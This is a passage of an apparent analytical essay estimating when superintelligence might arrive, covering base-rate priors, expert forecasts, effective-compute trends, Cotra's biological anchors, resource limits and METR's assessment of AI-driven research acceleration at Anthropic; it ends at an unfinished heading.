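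The rule also starts out far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given an even chance of success within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Part of the later fall in its estimates looks like learning from failure but only corrects that starting point.

Counting years gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If success depends on effort, the count should be in units of effort. Suppose, for illustration, that effort grew by 5 per cent a year from 1956 to 2026 and then stayed level. The next hundred years would contain about five times as much effort as all the years before, and Laplace's reasoning would give an 84 per cent chance of success. But if progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, a unit of effort will achieve less in 2080 than it did in 1980, and 84 per cent is too high.

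Tom Davidson addressed these problems in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's are semi-informative because they use a few facts, such as when the field began and how often comparable research efforts succeed, but ignore how close present systems seem to the goal. He replaced Laplace's even chance for the first year with an adjustable chance f. After n failures,

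P(success within m trials) = 1 − (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious goals in science and technology and chose a central value for f of 1/300 per year, with a plausible range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. Counted from 1956, these values give a 21 per cent chance of AGI in the century after 2026, with a range of 9 to 37 per cent. He also tried versions in which each trial was a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power used, so a decade of rapid growth contains many more trials than a decade of stagnation. Combining these approaches, he estimated the chance of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

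These low figures reflect only how much confidence the existence of a seventy-year-old research field justifies, so they do not conflict with the surveys. They exclude what the field has produced, so they would stay the same even if a general AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who uses them has to add evidence of the field's progress afterwards, and by 2026 that evidence is strong enough to outweigh a prior of 20 per cent.

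### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson tried to get a date out of experts without asking them to predict one. Around 2012 he began asking people who had worked in some branch of AI for about twenty years how far that branch had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5 to 10 per cent, and most people had noticed no acceleration. At a constant pace, the whole distance takes

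20 / 0.10 = 200 years or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years,

so Hanson expected human-level AI to take two to four centuries.

An advantage of Hanson's question is that it asks experts about the past twenty years of their own branch, which they have seen, rather than the next forty years of the whole field. An enthusiast who gives an early date for AGI may still admit that machine translation, for example, has improved only modestly. Hanson's low estimate also fit his view of AI as an accumulation of many specific skills. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The essay's own guess was that humans had about a 75 per cent chance of building human-level AI within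 300 years, barring major disasters, which at a constant rate is 37 per cent per century.

But nobody knows what 5 per cent of the distance to human-level vision looks like. If one piece of progress makes many later pieces easier, a branch can cover most of the distance shortly after appearing stuck. The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. Suppose progress runs at a rate r per year, which grows by a fraction g each year, and a share R of the distance remains. The time needed is

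T = (1/g) ln(1 + gR/r).

If progress speeds up by only 2 per cent a year, the same expert answers give about 76 to 108 years instead of two to four centuries. Counted from 2012, that means a date between 2088 and 2120, which could fall on either side of the deadline. Few researchers would notice a 2 per cent annual acceleration in their own field, so "no noticeable acceleration" hardly distinguishes it from steady progress.

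Hanson's pace fits the years since 2012 badly. At 5 to 10 per cent every twenty years, a branch would have covered another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance to human-level ability by 2026. In that time, language systems went from clumsy translation to writing software and answering questions in almost any subject, and a single kind of neural network took over much of the work that separate branches had done with separate methods. One general improvement now advances many branches at once, which his method cannot represent. Human-level AI could still take as long as he said if a few skills stay difficult, because a system has to master those too. Such a delay could occur despite rapid progress everywhere else, but it would no longer follow from his experts' answers.

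### How earlier forecasts have done

People who predict when AI will arrive have a poor reputation, and some of them deserve it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. The surveys show some of the same pattern. Müller and Bostrom's median was 28 years ahead, and the 2023 and 2026 medians were both 24 years ahead.

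This is a good reason to distrust 2050 as a date, but a weaker reason to doubt the century claim, which allows another sixty years. Simon's prediction was wrong by at least four decades, but if he had said "within a century", his deadline would be 2065.

More recent forecasts have tended to err the other way. A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the participants gave to the outcomes that occurred.

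| Outcome | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how much language models would improve would have got all four wrong. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was by 2024, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide than they had by then.

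The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results again outpaced most panel members' near-term expectations, this time on the fourth wave of questions. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI could complete software tasks that take an expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. By May 8, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. If that 60 per cent were spread evenly over the period, the chance of a solution by November 2026 would be only about 5 per cent.

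Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He found that events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

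Some forecasts have been more accurate, and some have predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most predictions of benchmark scores for that year were close, though forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

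Accurately predicting next year's benchmark scores doesn't seem to show who is right about the distant future. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted them about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree by decades if one thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. That is a reason to look at the trends themselves, and Sarma and colleagues note that models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

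The panel's 80 per cent is a sensible starting point for the century claim. There are three reasons to raise it: recent forecasts have erred on the late side, the century runs ten years longer, to 2110, and war and prohibition belong to a separate premise. The step from AGI to superintelligence is a reason to lower it, since the most-cited researchers of 2013 gave only an even chance of it happening within thirty years. On this outside evidence alone, the chance that a century is long enough is perhaps 85 per cent.

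## How computing power, algorithms, data and money set the pace

Surveys and base rates give a date for superintelligence but not its causes. Another way to judge whether a century is long enough is to look at what has improved AI so far: computing power, algorithms, data and the money that pays for them. AI systems may eventually speed up this work, but it helps to know first how far people could get without them.

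### Effective compute

Forecasters measure a training run in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The raw count understates progress, because a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute allows for this:

E = C × A

C is the number of operations in the run. A is the gain from better algorithms since a fixed starting year, measured as how many times more computation that year's algorithms would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 10^26 operations and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run's effective compute is 10^27 operations in 2020 terms.

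C and A multiply, so their yearly growth factors do too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year. Using fourfold for computation, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and rounding the gain from algorithms to threefold gives 12-fold.

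Most of the growth in computation comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and each year since 2023 a dollar has bought 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, so

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples annually. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Electricity use has grown more slowly, with the power required for training doubling roughly every year, according to a figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index cited in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

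Developers usually keep their training computation secret, but a rare disclosure suggests that computation has mattered less recently than these trends imply. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, if the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, one would now use about 5 × 10^27 operations, about fifty times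 McCandlish's figure.

Grok 4 improved disappointingly little for the computation it used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms. If computation grew fivefold a year, a 60 per cent share would mean that algorithms improved 11-fold a year, far above Ho's estimate. If computation in the leading models only doubled each year, the same share would mean a 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, which matches Ho's estimate. The slower growth in computation also fits McCandlish's disclosure better.

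Computing power still matters. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls it the key to AI progress, and developers use a lot of it on experiments to find out which algorithms work. A shortage of chips would therefore slow both factors in the formula.

Progress can also be measured without counting operations, by tracking models' loss after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in this loss for Anthropic's models, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss reflects the combined effect of computation, data and algorithms, but not what models gain from reinforcement learning afterwards.

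### Falling prices and faster benchmarks

The price of an existing AI ability can fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

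Prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may reflect shrinking profit margins. The rate also varies widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

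Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the prices that companies post. Adjusted for quality, these prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so use more text per task. Cheaper text will help developers run more experiments, but these prices are weak evidence of how soon anyone will reach abilities that no model has yet.

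For that, the speed of progress at the frontier is more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- the time horizon from the evaluator METR, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
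- WeirdML V2, a coding test in which a model has five attempts and no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the later results, extended the early part by one result and repeated the test. On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

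Two straight lines fit the progress in these measures well, which suggests that it sped up once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit almost as well, so the test can't rule out progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

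### Cotra's biological anchors

A growth rate gives a date only if there is a target to reach. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took a set of targets from biology in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training it would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

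The smallest target comes from a human childhood and youth. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then over about thirty years, or 10^9 seconds, it does

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

This is the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor is the largest because it counts the activity of every nervous system among the animals from which humans evolved. Cotra put this activity at roughly 10^25 operations a second, most of it in tiny creatures such as worms. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, that adds up to around 10^41 operations.

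Her other anchors start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and ask how long it would take to train. The computation is

C = F × H × D,

where F is the number of operations the network does per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs, and H is the horizon, the seconds of experience it takes to learn whether it did well. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning to run a company might have a horizon of years, which multiplies the cost by many millions. Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three ranges.

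| Anchor | What it assumes | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a person growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks to decades | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
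| Evolution | Training has to repeat the work of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all of these were too low. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and budgets to double every two years after that, up to about 1 per cent of American output. These assumptions gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

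Her assumptions about the pace now look slow. Computation per dollar has recently doubled every 1.7 years. By Ho's estimate, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, at least three times as fast as she assumed.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He observed that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that you can't predict one's consumption from the other's, and he thought the same was true of computation. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on what its builders know, and that a single good idea can reduce it by an amount that no fact about worms or brains would help predict.

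Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had already defended the report on narrower grounds, as a way to put limits on the date rather than predict it. If people could afford to repeat the whole of evolution, he would be surprised if they still couldn't build the AI.

Yudkowsky is right that the anchors are not strict limits in either direction. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime anchor of 10^24 without reaching human level in every area, and a future algorithm could need less than 10^24. The evolution anchor of 10^41 could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, counting only what happens in their nervous systems, and because evolution may have been lucky. Still, 10^41 is a severe test for the century claim, and Karnofsky's use of it has some force, because models can already answer most of the questions on a PhD-level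 science test even though no known training run has come within fourteen orders of magnitude of that figure.

### Closing a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If effective compute starts at E₀ and multiplies by g each year, the time it takes to reach 10^41 is

T = log(10^41 / E₀) / log g.

A start of 10^27 leaves fourteen orders of magnitude. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 leaves 14.3, which changes the answers very little.

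| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 10^27 | Years from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 13 | 13 |
| 2-fold | 47 | 48 |
| 1.5-fold | 80 | 81 |
| 1.38-fold | 100 | 102 |

If growth averages less than about 1.38-fold a year, closing the gap will take more than a century. Starting from Grok 4, growth must average at least 1.48-fold a year to close it by the original deadline of 2110, which is 84 years away.

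Secrecy about training runs makes only a modest difference to the estimate. If the true starting figure were 10^26, the wait would grow by eight months at 12-fold annual growth and by four years at 1.5-fold. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. Five years of improvement at Ho's rate multiply Grok 4's effective compute by about 180, which would leave a gap of only twelve orders of magnitude.

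Growth doesn't have to stay at 12-fold a year for long, and nobody expects it to. Five more years at that rate would cover 5.4 orders of magnitude. After that, growth of about 30 per cent a year would be just enough to cover the rest by the end of 2110.

### Why hardware can't do it alone

Present-day AI chips do roughly 10^12 operations for each joule of energy. At that efficiency, 10^41 operations would take

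10^41 / 10^12 = 10^29 joules.

The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is around 170 million years' worth. Chips a thousand times as efficient would still need 170,000 years' worth.

If a future project could use 1 per cent of the world's annual energy for a single training run, today's chips could perform 6 × 10^30 operations, about four orders of magnitude more than were used to train Grok 4. Better algorithms would have to supply the other ten of the fourteen orders of magnitude needed. If chips also became a thousand times as efficient, algorithms would still have to supply about seven.

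To gain ten orders of magnitude in 84 years, algorithms would have to become about 32 per cent more efficient every year. That is much slower than Ho's rate of 180 per cent, but nobody knows whether improvement can continue for so long. At Ho's rate, algorithms gained about five orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, and they would need to gain twice as many more. Some of the past gains came from one-time discoveries, such as the kind of network that all leading language models now use. On the other hand, a human being learns a language, a trade and a good deal of common sense with roughly 10^24 operations. Evolution prepared the brain for this, but the example shows that learning can be far more efficient than in today's models, which are trained on vastly more text than any person could read.

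### Chips, electricity and data

Hardware will limit training runs long before the world's energy supply does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total computing capacity over the past year at 2.6-fold. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while their developers take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. A developer that started with an eighth of the supply and doubled its share every year would be using all of it in three years.

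Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than nine months are uneconomic because chips and algorithms improve during the run, and it expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

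Chips are already scarce. The cost of renting computing power usually falls by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that it had risen by 30 per cent in four months. Electricity is less of an obstacle in the short run, because a company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. But if the power used for a training run started at a gigawatt and doubled every year, after about twelve years a single run would draw more power than the whole world now generates.

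Data could run short sooner. Training a network takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer gets the best result from a fixed amount of computation with about twenty tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then

C = 6ND and D = 20N, so C = 0.3 D².

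In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimate that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, counting repeated training on the same text. That is enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about 54 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs grow fivefold a year, developers would go from Grok 4's size to that limit in two and a half years. A run of 10^41 operations would need about two million times that much text.

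Developers can get somewhat further with the same text by training larger networks on it, which wastes computation, or by adding images, video and AI-written text. Reinforcement learning is a better option, because a model that practises on problems produces its own data. But a person or program must be able to check whether the model solved them.

### Money and the sell-off of autumn 2026

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for much longer. If the most expensive training run cost $1 billion in 2026, at that rate it would cost $100 billion within four years, and more than the world produces in a year by 2036. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so a hundred gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion, about an eighth of what the United States produces in a year. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, nearly all further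 progress has to come from better chips and better algorithms.

Revenue has so far helped to cover the costs. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors nevertheless lost some confidence in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported a sharp fall in AI-related shares that November in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares dropped by more than a tenth in each of two consecutive months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to new data centres.

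A crash in AI funding could delay superintelligence by years. Funders lost patience with AI in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each time the field took roughly a decade to recover. If effective compute stood still for the next ten years, the annual growth needed afterwards to reach 10^41 by 2110 would rise only slightly, from 1.48-fold to 1.56-fold. A real slump would probably slow progress less than that, because researchers would keep the algorithms they have and could buy unwanted chips cheaply. But predictions of superintelligence by 2030 would fail if effective compute stood still for those ten years.

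### Work that no program can check

All these calculations assume that more effective compute will eventually provide whatever abilities are missing. This is most plausible for work with checkable answers. Research taste, where AI still lags behind the best people, is a long-horizon skill in Cotra's terms, so training it takes more compute because a model needs so much experience to learn each lesson.

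Signs of the difference have already appeared. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although those two lead its capabilities index. Reasoning models are useful outside mathematics, which suggests that skills learnt on checkable problems carry over to some extent. Human judges can also score work that programs can't, but they are slow and expensive, and they may reward work that merely looks good.

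Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power as a real guide to the future, because these trends follow from hardware economics and large investments. They also warn that nobody has independently validated the influential models built on those trends. The weakest inference is from effective compute to ability, since effective compute can reach 10^41 on schedule while AI still lacks some essential skill.

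Still, the evolution anchor is far more than most of Cotra's scenarios require, and people could reach even that by 2110 if progress slowed to a small fraction of its present pace. The lack of long-horizon skills would remain an obstacle only if neither larger models nor eight decades of new ideas overcame it. If nothing stops the work and AI gives researchers no more help than it does now, the chance that the inputs arrive in time is about 0.9, slightly higher than the outside evidence alone suggests.

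## How AI systems that do AI research change the timeline

The estimate of 0.9 assumes AI will never give researchers more help than it does now. This assumption is too cautious, because the leading companies are trying to automate their own research and are making progress. Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a researcher or laboratory gets done. If uplift keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, superintelligence could come much sooner than trends in chips and spending imply.

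### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

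METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dated unreleased models by the day most employees could start using them. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of doing the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

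METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thought that other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Combined with the central estimate of 1.9, the guess implies

1.9 = 1 + 0.72 + 0.18,

where 1 is the old pace, 0.72 is what AI adds and 0.18 is what everything else adds.

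Outsiders can't check that division because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it wrote that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the redacted material probably doesn't contain decisive proof.

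Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

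### Delegated tasks and automated research

A faster pace doesn't show how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In August the company reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company merges, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In an analysis listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

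Anthropic also tracks how automated its research is. Benjamin Todd extrapolated these data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the extrapolation as consistent with METR's findings. But the extrapolation assumes that the last levels of automation are no harder to reach than the early ones. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".

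Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks is not the same as automating the process they belong to. A laboratory might hand over every piece of work that somebody can describe clearly, and still need people to choose the work, notice that a question was badly posed and decide when to drop a project. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If each part has to wait for the other, the whole process speeds up by

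1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI does half the work of research, the research can go at most twice as fast, however quick the AI is. If AI does 90 per cent, the limit is ten times as fast. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few per cent of the work, which is probably the hardest to automate.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They point out that benchmarks mainly test software engineering and cover the choice of ideas poorly. As AI takes on more of the work, they expect people to spend more time checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. That checking could then limit how fast research proceeds.

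AI systems already show some ability to judge research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. But picking the better of two ideas proposed by others is a much narrower task than deciding which problems a laboratory should take on.

### Labour, experiments and the cause of the speed-up

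If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Effective compute grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share w of the growth, and only they speed up, then doubling the total requires them to improve

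1 + 1/w

times as fast. That is 3 times for a share of one half and 2.5 times for two thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by x multiplies algorithmic progress only by the square root of x. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra assumed a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raised her guess for the labour increase to about 10 times, because several months of faster progress would have used up the easier ideas. She compared this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

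Anthropic's staff also reported speedups from the latest model in informal polls, which they answered with emoji. The reported figure reached 12-fold in October 2026. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and for counting one missing answer as a negative one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tested the large figures by asking what else they would imply. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He used a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the rate of software progress is

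P = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone gives 2^0.55, or 1.46 times the progress. Doubling compute alone gives 1.37 times, and doubling both gives exactly 2.

If AI made researchers seven times as fast, research would progress about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). A company would then rather lose 91 per cent of its experimental compute than its AI models, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. Tadepalli calculated that the company would also rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its models. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

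OpenAI has asked its own researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, the answer about compute implies an uplift of

(1 / 0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34,

and an overall acceleration of only about 1.10 to 1.12. However, the question compares new models with an older one, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies.

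Extra experiments could explain much of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for research. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers become K times as productive has good reason to give them K times as much compute. Progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K,

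with labour contributing 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale and compute 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same way leaves 44 per cent for AI labour and 36 per cent for experiments.

The division depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the post assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same. AI labour would get the full 80 per cent only if that unit cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Chips are scarce, so the cost would probably rise somewhat.

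Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI supplied more ideas worth testing, then in one sense AI caused them. But the distinction matters for forecasts because a company can copy AI researchers cheaply, while every additional experiment needs chips, and the company can divert only so many chips from customers and training runs.

Another possible explanation, which requires hardly any uplift, is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In an entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its progress was roughly linear before and after. Such a delay would help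 explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers.

Google DeepMind's recent models are another reason to doubt that AI uplift is already decisive. Tadepalli argues that if it were, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up with rivals that had better internal models, yet it largely closed the public gap. DeepMind could still be behind on unreleased systems. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that AI is making a real contribution, but the uplift could be anywhere from perhaps 1.3 to nearly 10.

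### When the loop sustains itself

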